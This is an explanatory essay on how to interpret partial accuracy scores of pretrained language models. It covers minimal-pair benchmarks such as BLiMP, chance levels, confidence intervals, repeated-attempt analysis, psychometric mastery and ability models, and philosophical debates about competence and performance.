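# What partial accuracy shows about whether a pretrained model knows a task

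## What an accuracy score measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Researchers test what a model can do, and they most often report its accuracy, the share of test items it answers correctly under one fixed way of testing. Models routinely score well below 100%. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, some readers will say it knows the task, others that it half knows it, and others that a system that fails one item in five does not know it at all. Understanding how the score is produced helps to decide between these answers.

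### Pretrained models and benchmarks

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. Developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model gets no separate training in grammar or arithmetic, so it learned whatever it can do in either by predicting text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 after training it on 40 gigabytes of web pages, which *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) estimates to be about 8 billion tokens.

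Pretrained models are commonly applied to a particular task by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting means giving the model the task as text to continue, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the model further, for a much shorter time, on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, traces the practice of pretraining and then fine-tuning to ULMFiT, a 2018 model. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a good score after training on labelled examples could reflect what the model already knew or what the examples taught it, so the score alone doesn't show what the *pretrained* model knew.

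A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or problems, called items, with agreed correct answers and a scoring rule. For example, BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 simple items, and each set tests one point of English grammar.

### Comparing two sentences

A BLiMP item contains no question. It is a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ in one point, where the difference makes one of them acceptable and the other not. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" are such a pair, and the point at issue is subject-verb agreement, the English rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. The tester has the model compute a probability for each sentence by going through it word by word and adding up the logarithms:

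log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2, given word 1) + log P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) + …

If the acceptable sentence has the higher total, the item counts as correct. The model doesn't have to state a rule or write anything.

The test compares two sentences, rather than checking whether the model gives a single bad sentence a low probability, because probability depends on more than grammar. Li gives the example of "Those narwhals come from Tuktoyaktuk", which is grammatical but full of rare words, so a model may well assign it a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The car are yellow". No single threshold would sort sentences like these correctly. The sentences in a minimal pair have the same length and nearly all the same words, so the tester can attribute the difference in probability to the verb ending.

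There are several ways to score these pairs. Warstadt and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole sentences. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large survey of models across many benchmarks, uses the average log-probability per token on the same pairs. A third option is to stop at the verb and compare only "annoy" with "annoys" after the shared beginning "The cats". These methods can disagree, since a model might score "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" is likelier after "are", whatever it predicted at the verb. Warstadt and colleagues found that the whole-sentence and partial methods gave similar results when averaged over many sets of pairs, but one model of the period, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject-verb agreement when they scored whole sentences.

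### Scoring written answers

The other usual method has the model write something. The tester supplies a prompt such as "423 × 17 =", the model continues it, and a program checks whether the continuation is identical to the stored answer, 7191. This is scoring by exact match. It is cheap and needs no judge, and it is also very literal: "7,191" fails unless somebody has told the program to ignore commas. Some tasks have no single correct string at all. For those, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes tests that grade answers against a written list of criteria, a rubric, and notes that the grader in automated testing is often another language model. (The Network is a group of ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that works on common methods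 for testing AI.)

Many problems can be tested either by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to given answers or by letting it write its own. Suppose a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The coat costs 1.50 dollars, but the tempting answer is 3 dollars. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested models on puzzles of this kind in both ways. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the tempting one in one condition, and in the other they let the model write freely and sorted its outputs by hand into correct, tempting and neither. The puzzle was the same in both conditions, but the second gave the model many more ways to go wrong and a much smaller chance of being right by luck.

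### Chance level

The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 50 percent for a minimal pair and 25 percent for a question with four options. It is practically zero for a multiplication problem with a free-form answer, because a guesser would have to pick the right number out of thousands.

A score of 80% therefore means different things on different tests. When each question has two options, it is 30 points above chance, and scores below 50% do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses, which is why test-makers sometimes apply a correction for guessing. When models write their own answers, luck adds almost nothing to the score, but exact-match grading can reject answers that are right in substance.

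A model that guesses between two options has less than a one in a billion chance of getting 80 or more of 100 items right. On a ten-item test, guessing produces eight or more right answers about one time in eighteen, so a high score on a short test is weaker evidence against guessing. But beating chance doesn't show that a model knows the task. Warstadt and colleagues included a crude 5-gram model in their comparison, which predicts each word from counts of word sequences up to five words long. It scored 61.2 percent over all 67,000 pairs, which is far too high to be luck, yet hardly anyone would say that a table of word counts knows English grammar. On one category of items, which involves leaving out repeated nouns, the same model scored 36.9 percent. That is too far below chance to be random, so the counts must have steered it towards the wrong sentence.

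The chance level also depends on how the tester lays out the options. A model that tends to answer "1" will look skilled on a test where the first option is usually correct. When Hu and Frank asked models to choose between "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2", they showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50 percent.

### Sampling error

The 100 items in a test are usually a sample from a much larger number that somebody could have written. Another hundred of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, with nothing changed in the model. This variation is sampling error, and a confidence interval is the standard way to express it. For a proportion such as 80 out of 100, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed share correct, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits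 are:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For p = 0.8 and n = 100, the centre is 0.789 and the margin is 0.078 on either side, so the interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent. The model could therefore fail nearly three in ten items of this kind, or about one in eight. With 800 right out of 1,000, the interval would shrink to about 77 to 82 percent.

Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ), which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For 80 of 100 it gives 72 to 88 percent, which is close to the Wilson interval, but it is unreliable when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. For a model with 100 right out of 100, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 96 to 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against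 the simpler formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and many tests are that small.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that the interval could describe. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If only these 100 items matter, and the model gives the same answers every time, then its accuracy is exactly 80 percent and there is no sampling error to report. According to a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, the ordinary interval around an average is too wide for benchmark accuracy and about right for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show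 that they differ on similar questions in general.

### From a score to a capability

A tester can directly report that a model scored 80 percent on a particular sample of items under particular conditions, but people usually want to know whether the model is capable of doing the task. Answering that from the score requires three inferences: from the sample to the whole task, from performance under those conditions to the model's underlying capacity, and from a matter of degree to a yes or no.

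A confidence interval around an accuracy score covers only other items drawn in the same way. "Subject-verb agreement", as people ordinarily mean it, includes kinds of sentence that the test-makers may have left out or included only in small numbers. GPT-2 scored 89.0 percent on BLiMP's agreement items, close to the 90.9 percent of individual human judges. But Warstadt and colleagues also found that GPT-2 did 22 points worse when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and its verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", than when there was no such noun. GPT-2 would have scored higher on a benchmark without those sentences, and the interval around that score could have been narrow without showing that anything was missing.

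BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already responded to the concern about implausibility, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the comparison is still fair. That seems right, but it doesn't address the lack of variety. A thousand sentences from one template are weaker evidence about a rule of English than a thousand with varied structures. Warstadt and colleagues also warn against taking a good score as proof of human-like knowledge, and suggest testing agreement on made-up words as a further check.

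Test conditions can also change the score. Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the same minimal pairs in two ways. They directly compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and they also prompted the model to say which sentence was more grammatical. The direct comparison generally gave higher accuracy, and two model families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above chance when prompted. Someone who saw only the prompted scores would have concluded that these models could not tell the sentences apart. The difference between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models.

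Those models are now several generations old, and the same prompts might barely lower a current model's score, but the general worry remains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to experiment with prompts and settings, because otherwise they risk badly misjudging what a model can do. It also warns against the opposite error, tuning the procedure so closely to a test that the score overstates the model's ability. The difference between what a model can do and how it scores resembles a much older distinction in linguistics, between competence and performance. The Network also asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret the results.

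Accuracy scoring turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no result for each item, and anyone who uses the total to declare a capability present or absent does the same again. A model earns one point for finding "The cats annoy Tim" more probable than the ungrammatical sentence paired with it, whether it finds it a thousand times more probable or only slightly more. Li reports that Niu and Penn criticised accuracy in 2020 because it discards the size of the preference and so hides differences between models. On the whole of BLiMP, GPT-2 scored 81.5 percent and individual human judges scored 88.6, but no point on the scale marks where knowing English grammar begins. A model may have a capability to some degree, or it may either have the rule or lack it, with its accuracy an imperfect sign of which. The same percentage fits both possibilities, so choosing between them requires other evidence,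 such as which items the model failed and whether it would fail them again.

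## What can lie behind a score of 80 percent

Suppose a model gets 80 items right on a test of 100 items with two options each. It might reliably answer most of the items correctly and be unable to do the rest, or it might have about an 80 percent chance of getting each item right. Most people would describe what the model knows quite differently in these two cases, but the score is the same because accuracy is an average over items.

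Models that score 80 percent can differ in their item success probabilities, which are how often a model would get each item right over repeated attempts. On a 100-item test, a model has 100 of these probabilities. Accuracy estimates their mean, and very different sets of values can have the same mean.

### Three models with the same score

In Case A, the model gets 80 items right on every attempt and the other 20 wrong on every attempt. In Case B, every item has a success probability of 0.8, so the model could fail any of them. In Case C, the model knows the answers to 60 items and guesses on the other 40, where it is right half the time.

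A tester can tell the three cases apart by giving the model the same test again and counting the items it gets right both times. In Case A, the model gets the same 80 items right, so the count is 80. In Case B, each item has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of being right twice, so the count is about 64. In Case C, the model gets its 60 known items right both times and guesses right twice on about a quarter of the other 40, so the count is about 70.

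| Expected number of items | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Right on both of two attempts | 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Right on exactly one of two | 0 | 32 | 20 |
| Wrong on both | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Right on all of ten attempts | 80 | 11 | 60 |

There is a simple formula behind the second row:

share right on both attempts = accuracy² + variance of the item success probabilities

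With an accuracy of 0.8, the first term is always 0.64. Anything above that comes from the variance between items, which is 0.16 in Case A, zero in Case B and 0.06 in Case C.

With only 100 items, two attempts may not be enough to tell Case B from Case C, because the number of items right on both attempts would typically be within 5 of 64 in Case B and within 3 of 70 in Case C. Ten attempts would distinguish them, because a model of the Case B kind would get only about 11 items right all ten times. More attempts also separate patterns that give the same results on two attempts. For example, a model that always fails 9 items and has a 0.875 probability of success on each of the other 91 would score about 80, with about 70 items right on both attempts, as in Case C. With a third attempt, it would get about 61 items right all three times, compared with 65 in Case C.

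The attempts have to be able to differ. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so a second run will normally repeat the first. Repeating a test with minimal pairs will normally give the same result too. Every model then looks like Case A, regardless of what the tester would have found by letting its answers vary.

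A consistent answer may also be a guess. A model that doesn't know the answers to 40 of the 100 items may still slightly favour one option on each, and at a temperature of zero it will choose that option every time. About 20 of those 40 answers will be right by chance. The model will then get the same 80 or so items right on every run, although it knows only 60. Repeating the same test won't reveal this, but swapping the options or rewording the items might. This is one reason some criteria for a capability require right answers across several presentations.

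### Correcting for guesses

The usual correction for guessing assumes Case C: the test-taker knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly among m options on the rest. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives:

k = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For a score of 80 percent on two-option items, k is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. With four options, k is about 73 percent. On two-option tests, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives the same result, 80 − 20 = 60.

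The formula gives 60 percent for Cases A and B as well. In Case A the model gets 80 items right without any luck, so the correction wrongly removes 20 points. In Case B it is hard to say that the model "knows" any particular 60 items. The corrected score can be negative. The 5-gram model's 36.9 percent on one category of BLiMP becomes −26 percent, because its errors there did not come from blind guessing. When all models answer every item of the same test, the correction does not change their ranking, since it only stretches the scale.

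### When the failures have something in common

Case A doesn't specify which 20 items the model fails. They might be scattered across the test or all be of one kind. Suppose the test is about subject-verb agreement, and 20 of its items have a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, the kind of item on which GPT-2 did worse. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will get the 80 simple items right and the other 20 wrong. Its rule is a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives the right answer on many items but isn't the rule being tested.

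Sorting the items by type can distinguish this model from one with scattered failures. Repeating the test can't, because each model would get the same 80 items right again. If 20 failures were spread over the 100 items at random, about four would fall among the 20 items with an intervening noun, but this model misses all 20. That is also very different from not knowing the answers, because a model that guessed would get about ten right and would miss all 20 only about once in a million tests. Wrong answer keys could explain a few items that every model fails, but probably not a whole category. A tester who tries enough ways of sorting the items will eventually find a category with too many failures by chance, so it is better to choose the categories beforehand or confirm the finding on new items.

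When failures cluster like this, the score depends heavily on the mix of items. The nearest-noun model would score 95 percent on a test with five such items and 50 percent on a test with fifty. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in *From Scores to Skills*. They labelled 101 questions from a Chinese finance benchmark with the concepts each one required, and found that a few concepts dominated, with commercial law alone coming up 13 times. By their estimate, Gemini 1.5 had a firm grasp of 13 of the 38 concepts, as many as any model they tested, but it answered only 66 percent of the questions correctly. One of the Doubao models scored 85 percent with a firm grasp of only six concepts. They attribute Gemini's lower score to its weakness on the concepts the benchmark tested most often.

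### What a model can do and how steadily it does it

On tasks where guessing rarely works, repeated attempts let us split the score in a useful way. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues, separates aptitude, roughly what a model achieves when an attempt goes well, from unreliability, how much its results vary between attempts. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) adapt the idea to agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating software. They compare an agent's "floor", the share of tasks it solves on every attempt, with its "ceiling", the share it solves at least once.

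Their illustration has ten tasks with four attempts at each, and 24 of the 40 attempts succeed, for a pass rate of 60 percent. In the first version, the agent solves six tasks every time and four never, so the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time are both 60 percent. In the second, it solves six tasks on three of the four attempts, three tasks on two, and one task never, so it solves 90 percent of the tasks at least once but none every time. In the third, it solves three tasks every time, five some of the time, and two never, so it solves 80 percent at least once and 30 percent every time.

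Lia and Roy Dipta also measured this for 13 models, each of which made four attempts at 618 tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password or sending a payment. A program checked whether the apps' records were correct afterward. On the ordinary version of the tasks, three models had pass rates close to 80 percent: GPT-5.6 Luna (79.6), GPT-5.6 Terra (81.8) and Claude Sonnet 5 (83.1). These models solved 90 to 93 percent of the tasks at least once. The share they solved every time was 24 to 26 points lower, so it was somewhere between 64 and 69 percent.

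Neither Case A nor Case B fits those figures. In Case A, a model would have solved the same 80 percent of tasks on every attempt and none of the others. In Case B, it would have solved nearly 100 percent of tasks at least once in four attempts, and 41 percent all four times. The published results for pairs of attempts imply that the three models would solve 73 to 76 percent of tasks twice in a row, which is again between the 64 percent expected in Case B and the 80 percent expected in Case A. The outcome was the same on all four attempts for most tasks and varied for about a quarter of them.

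Weaker models can be inconsistent on nearly every task they can solve. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B had a pass rate of 33 percent, solving 65 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 8 percent every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 13 models, the gap between those two percentages was just 9 points. When Lia and Roy Dipta planted misleading messages and faults in the apps, Sol's pass rate fell from 92.5 to 29.5 percent and the gap widened to 27 points. Most of the fall in pass rate came from tasks that Sol no longer solved on any attempt.

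With more attempts, a model is more likely to get an item right at least once and less likely to get it right every time, so a report should give the number of attempts alongside both shares. The split is unreliable for two-option items, because a model that guesses will get about 94 percent of them right at least once in four attempts.

### All-or-nothing mastery and continuous ability

Repeated attempts show a pattern of success but not the reason for it. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, has two main kinds of explanation for why a test-taker passes some items and fails others.

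One kind treats a skill as something that a test-taker either has or lacks. Possession of the skill is called mastery, and models of this kind are known as cognitive diagnosis models. A common one is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It starts from a table of which skills each item needs, the Q-matrix. A test-taker with every skill that an item needs will still fail it sometimes, with probability s, for slip. A test-taker who lacks one or more of the skills will pass it sometimes, with probability g, for guess:

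P(correct) = 1 − s, if the test-taker has all the skills the item needs

P(correct) = g, if any of them is missing

The "and" in the name means that a person needs every skill the task requires. Someone who has two of three required skills has no better chance of answering correctly than someone who has none.

Suppose a model has the skills for 75 of the 100 items, with a slip probability of 5 percent, and lacks at least one skill needed for the other 25, with a guess probability of 35 percent. Its expected accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. In this theory a "guess" is any right answer without the skill, including one from a shortcut, so its probability can be above or below the chance level. If slips and guesses are independent across attempts, the model would get about 71 items right on both of two attempts, nearly the same number as in Case C. All three cases are special cases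 of DINA. Case A has no slips or lucky guesses, Case C has no slips and a guess probability of 0.5, and in Case B the model has all the skills and slips on one item in five.

Item response theory is the other kind of explanation. It puts test-takers and items on a single continuous scale, and success depends on how far ability exceeds difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, with θ for ability and b for difficulty:

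P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. A chance of 80 percent means odds of four to one, so ability exceeds difficulty by ln 4, or about 1.39. The same model passes an item 2 units harder 35 percent of the time, since the difference is then −0.61, and an item 2 units easier 97 percent of the time. Its chance of success changes gradually with difficulty, so there is no point on the scale where it begins to have the skill.

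A continuous ability gives Case B if all 100 items are equally difficult, but it can also produce something very close to Case A. If 80 items have difficulties five units below the model's ability and 20 have difficulties five units above it, the success probabilities are 0.993 for the easier items and 0.007 for the harder ones. A sharp division between items that a model always passes and items that it always fails therefore doesn't show that the underlying skill is all-or-nothing.

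Common extensions of the Rasch model give each item a second number, its discrimination, which sets how steeply success rises with ability, and sometimes a third for guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the three-number version, in which the success rate falls toward the chance level instead of zero as ability decreases. In this version, a score of 80 percent on a two-option item with ordinary discrimination means that ability exceeds difficulty by only ln 1.5, or about 0.41. On an item 2 units harder, the model would still be right 58 percent of the time, mostly by luck.

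Partial-mastery models keep the list of separate skills but let a test-taker have each skill to a degree, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, someone with degree d of a skill passes an item that needs it with probability d(1 − s) + (1 − d)g. With d = 0.75 and the same slip and guess probabilities as before, this is again 0.80. But the 0.75 now applies to every item alike, rather than being the share of items for which the model had the skills, so the number right on both attempts drops from 71 to 64.

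A degree of mastery is easily confused with a probability of mastery. Someone who fits DINA to data may report that a model has a skill with probability 0.75. DINA assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, so the 0.75 reflects uncertainty about which is the case.

### Why one skill's score cannot decide between them

Now suppose that all 100 items need the same single skill and are equally hard. A model gets about 80 right, and when it tries them again, 64 are right both times, as in Case B. On the all-or-nothing view of mastery, the model could have the skill and slip 20 percent of the time. On the continuous-ability view, its ability could exceed the difficulty of these items by 1.39. On the partial-mastery view, it could have the skill to degree 0.75. The model could even, in principle, lack the skill and have another method that works 80 percent of the time.

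Each of these accounts gives every item an independent 0.8 probability of success. Whichever account is true, the probability of a particular sequence of results is 0.8 for each right answer multiplied by 0.2 for each wrong one. The accounts therefore fit the results equally well, and more attempts from this model or more items of the same kind won't change that.

Harder items can help distinguish continuous ability from mastery with occasional slips. Suppose that longer sentences requiring the same agreement rule are 2 units harder. If ability is continuous, accuracy should drop to 35 percent on these sentences, whereas mastery with a fixed slip probability would keep it at 80 percent. But if accuracy does drop to 35 percent, a supporter of mastery can reply that long sentences cause more slips, and give those items a slip probability of 65 percent. This reply is consistent with the theory,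 because DINA allows a separate slip probability for each item. However, a slip probability that high stretches the ordinary meaning of a slip, which suggests an occasional lapse.

Testing many models on the same items helps more. If success depends on one all-or-nothing skill, models that have it will share one success rate and models that lack it will share a lower one, so scores will cluster around, say, 80 and 35 percent, with few in between. If success depends on a continuous ability, scores can fall anywhere. This test also becomes less informative as the number of skills grows. With 28 skills there are 2²⁸ possible combinations, about 268 million, and the scores of models with different combinations could spread out as smoothly as those of models with different amounts of one ability.

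Lastly, a tester can look for the cause of the failures. If the failures disappear when the model has more room to work or a clearer question, it makes sense to call them slips, though this depends on how one defines a capability and which conditions should count.

### What happened when researchers fitted these models

Researchers have fitted measurement models to language models several times since 2025, using both kinds of theory. They treat each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark item as an exam question.

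Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 competition problems from the hardest level of the MATH mathematics benchmark. The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that stopped taking entries in March 2025. They first dropped every model and every problem with less than 5 percent correct. Then they used the text of the problems and solutions to sort the problems into 28 groups by skill, and revised this first Q-matrix using the pattern of right and wrong answers. For example, they first listed only the range of functions as the skill for a problem that asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola. After using the answers, they added solving equations, which the solution does require.

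On average, models that lacked a required skill still solved 15 percent of the problems, and models that had all the required skills failed about half. (The paper gives a figure of 0.53, but its notation and wording conflict on whether this is the rate of success or failure.) A teacher wouldn't call a success rate of around 50 percent mastery, but in DINA the word means only that a test-taker belongs to the group with the higher success rate. The problems were very hard, which may explain the high failure rate, but an all-or-nothing account of skills has no natural way to represent differences in difficulty among problems that require the same skill.

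The fitted skills also added little to the overall ranking of the models, since a model's average probability of mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy. The profiles could still be informative about particular strengths. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen models were strong in nearly every skill while DeepSeek models were uneven. However, the main evidence that the method recovers true profiles comes from simulated data. In the harder simulations, with 30 skills and 1,000 items, about 98 percent of its verdicts on individual skills were right, but it recovered the complete profile for only 51 to 61 percent of the simulated models. The two groups' success rates differed by 40 points in those simulations and by 32 to 38 points in the real data. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the profiles predicted answers to problems left out of the fitting.

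Kuang and colleagues used a much smaller data set with more careful labels. Three finance specialists wrote 210 questions on the syllabus of the Chinese accountancy exam, three for each of 70 concepts, and 30 models answered them. The fitting method assigned graded values and counted a concept as mastered if its value was above 0.9. GLM4 was credited with 40 mastered concepts, the most of any model, though its accuracy was 63 percent, while a Doubao model with 84 percent accuracy was credited with 34. If that is right, accuracy can be quite misleading about how many concepts a model has mastered.

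These results call for caution. With three questions per concept, a model of the Case B kind, which has no strong or weak concepts, would get all three right on about 36 of the 70 concepts in a single run. Kuang and colleagues reduced this kind of luck by having each model answer every question ten times and averaging the results, but three questions are still little evidence for judging a concept. They report that their method reproduced 94 percent of the responses, against 71 and 75 percent for two alternatives. The method had been fitted to those same responses, so the figure shows how closely it can describe the data but doesn't test how well it predicts new responses. They also checked that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed all six questions on two concepts that it had supposedly not mastered, which is reassuring but uses the same answers again.

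Kearns took the continuous approach in an Oxford master's thesis, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences five underlying abilities, which in turn influence its scores through a curve whose minimum is the chance level. Whatever the abilities don't explain counts as measurement error. Kearns assumes that all questions in a subtask are equally difficult, so that a curve meant for single questions can be applied to whole subtasks.

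In a simpler version, with straight lines instead of a curve and without model size, one ability accounted for 72 percent of the variation shared by the subtasks. The full version divided that variation more evenly, with the three largest abilities at 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns had suspected that the single dominant ability was a stand-in for model size. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same division as the full version, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, so most of the change seems to come from the curve.

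Kearns then held out one subtask at a time, fitted its scores on the weakest 80 percent of models and predicted the scores of the rest. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method that ignores measurement error and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, which could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of the difference in average error came from a single subtask.

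Microsoft's *ADeLe* uses 18 scales instead of one. It rates each item from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of abilities such as attention, reasoning and domain knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, which is also where ability equals difficulty in the Rasch model. Microsoft applied this to 15 models and reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B would succeed on new tasks, better than traditional methods. How good that is depends on how often the models succeeded, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80 percent of items right would be correct 80 percent of the time. Microsoft also observes that the same model can score above 90 percent on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15 percent on a demanding one. On the Rasch scale, the two tests differ in difficulty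 by about four units.

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the two theories directly against each other. It fitted a partial-mastery model with 100 skills to data from 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks, and compared this model with a version of item response theory that gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination. Both methods predicted answers left out of the fitting data, on items for which the data included other models' answers. They were compared on AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Item response theory predicted better, with an AUC of 86.2 percent against 81.7 percent for the skill model.

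A single number for each language model predicted its answers better than a profile of 100 skills. That counts against the idea that knowledge of specific skills mainly decides success, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Item response theory learned two numbers for each item directly from the answers, whereas Arda and colleagues' method estimated difficulty from the item's text. Their method could therefore make predictions for completely new items, which standard item response theory can't do. On those items it reached an AUC of 72.2 percent, somewhat below the 75.4 percent of a larger neural network with unlabelled abilities.

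The profiles had a different advantage, which was stability. When Arda and colleagues retrained their method from new random starting points, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For the network with unlabelled abilities, the correlation was about zero, or between 0.10 and 0.43 after they rotated the results to match as closely as possible. Human judges also accepted 84 percent of a sample of the skill labels. A profile must be stable in this way to be read as a description of a model, but a method could return the same wrong profile every time.

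None of these studies fits both all-or-nothing mastery and continuous ability to the same answers and compares their predictions on new ones, so it remains open which describes language models better. The success rate such fits estimate also differs from a particular model's chance of passing a particular item. In the data Kearns used, a model's answer was always the option letter it gave the highest probability, so it would give the same answer again. A predicted success rate of 80 percent on such data describes how often comparable models pass comparable items, not how often one model would pass the same item on repeated attempts. Kuang and colleagues collected ten answers per question, which could have shown how often each model passed each item, but they averaged the answers before fitting.

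## What it takes to have a capability

A child who writes that 27 + 35 is 52 hasn't learned to carry, and it's natural to judge a model by its mistakes in the same way. On this view, a model that scores 80 percent doesn't know the task, because a model that knew it would not get a fifth of the answers wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who knows a rule applies it correctly wherever it applies, unless something interferes.
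2. The model gets a fifth of the cases wrong.
3. Nothing interfered.
4. So the model doesn't know the rule.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The score supports step 2 if the answer key is right and the grader didn't reject correct answers because of their format. Steps 1 and 3 depend on what it means to have an ability and what counts as interference.

### Whether knowledge allows for mistakes

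In "Ifs and Cans" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He means that he tried and could have succeeded in exactly those conditions, not that he would have succeeded with less wind or a smoother green. If Austin is right, someone can have an ability, try to use it in ordinary conditions, and fail.

Every failure has some cause, so a defender of step 1 could always reply that something interfered, such as a twitch of the wrist in Austin's putt. But if any cause counts as interference, no failure could refute step 1, and step 3 would always be false, because a model's wrong answers also have causes in its computation. The argument works only if we can say what counts as interference before looking at the mistakes. On any plausible list made that way, Austin's putt is a counterexample to step 1.

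Another reply is that putting is a physical skill, and that knowing a rule is different. The rule of addition gives one answer for every sum, and we don't expect someone who has grasped it to miss one easy sum in five. We do accept more failure in some tasks than in others. Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, points out that even the best baseball player hits a home run only 9 percent of the time, yet we say that such a player knows how to hit one. We wouldn't say that someone who got 9 percent of sums right knows how to add. Still, people who know addition well sometimes make mistakes in a long column of figures, even when nothing is distracting them. Step 1 would be more plausible if it said that anyone who knows a rule *nearly always* applies it correctly. But whoever makes the argument would then also have to defend the premise that 80 percent isn't close enough to "nearly always".

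### Competence and performance

Step 3 is the claim that nothing interfered. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue affect performance, so a speaker who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar.

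Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to language models. They give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Several changes can likewise raise a model's score without altering its parameters, such as putting solved examples in the prompt, having the model write out intermediate steps, or changing how its output tokens are chosen or how the input is split into tokens. In their view, these changes bring out a capability the model already had. Drawing on the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), they add that testing two models under identical conditions may be unfair, since the same prompt can hamper one model more than the other.

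It is harder to say what counts as interference for a model than for a person. We know before we see Kevin's results that poor light interferes with judging vases, but a tester often learns that a prompt was bad only when another prompt scores higher. It can also be unclear whether a change removed an obstacle or provided help. Suppose a model fails at 423 × 17 when it has to answer immediately, but succeeds when it writes out the steps. Either the demand for an immediate answer interfered, or the written steps gave the model something it lacked. We would usually say the former about a person, because we let people use paper without doubting that they can multiply, but there is no settled convention for models.

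The answer also depends on where the model ends and the test conditions begin. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They treat the procedure that picks a token from those scores as part of the test conditions. This matters for Case B, the model with an 80 percent chance of success on every item. Suppose each answer is a single token and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.8. If the procedure picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will answer about 80 percent of the items correctly. At a temperature of zero, it would answer all of them correctly, since the right token is always the most probable one. If the random choice is part of the test conditions, it interfered on every item the model got wrong, and step 3 is false.

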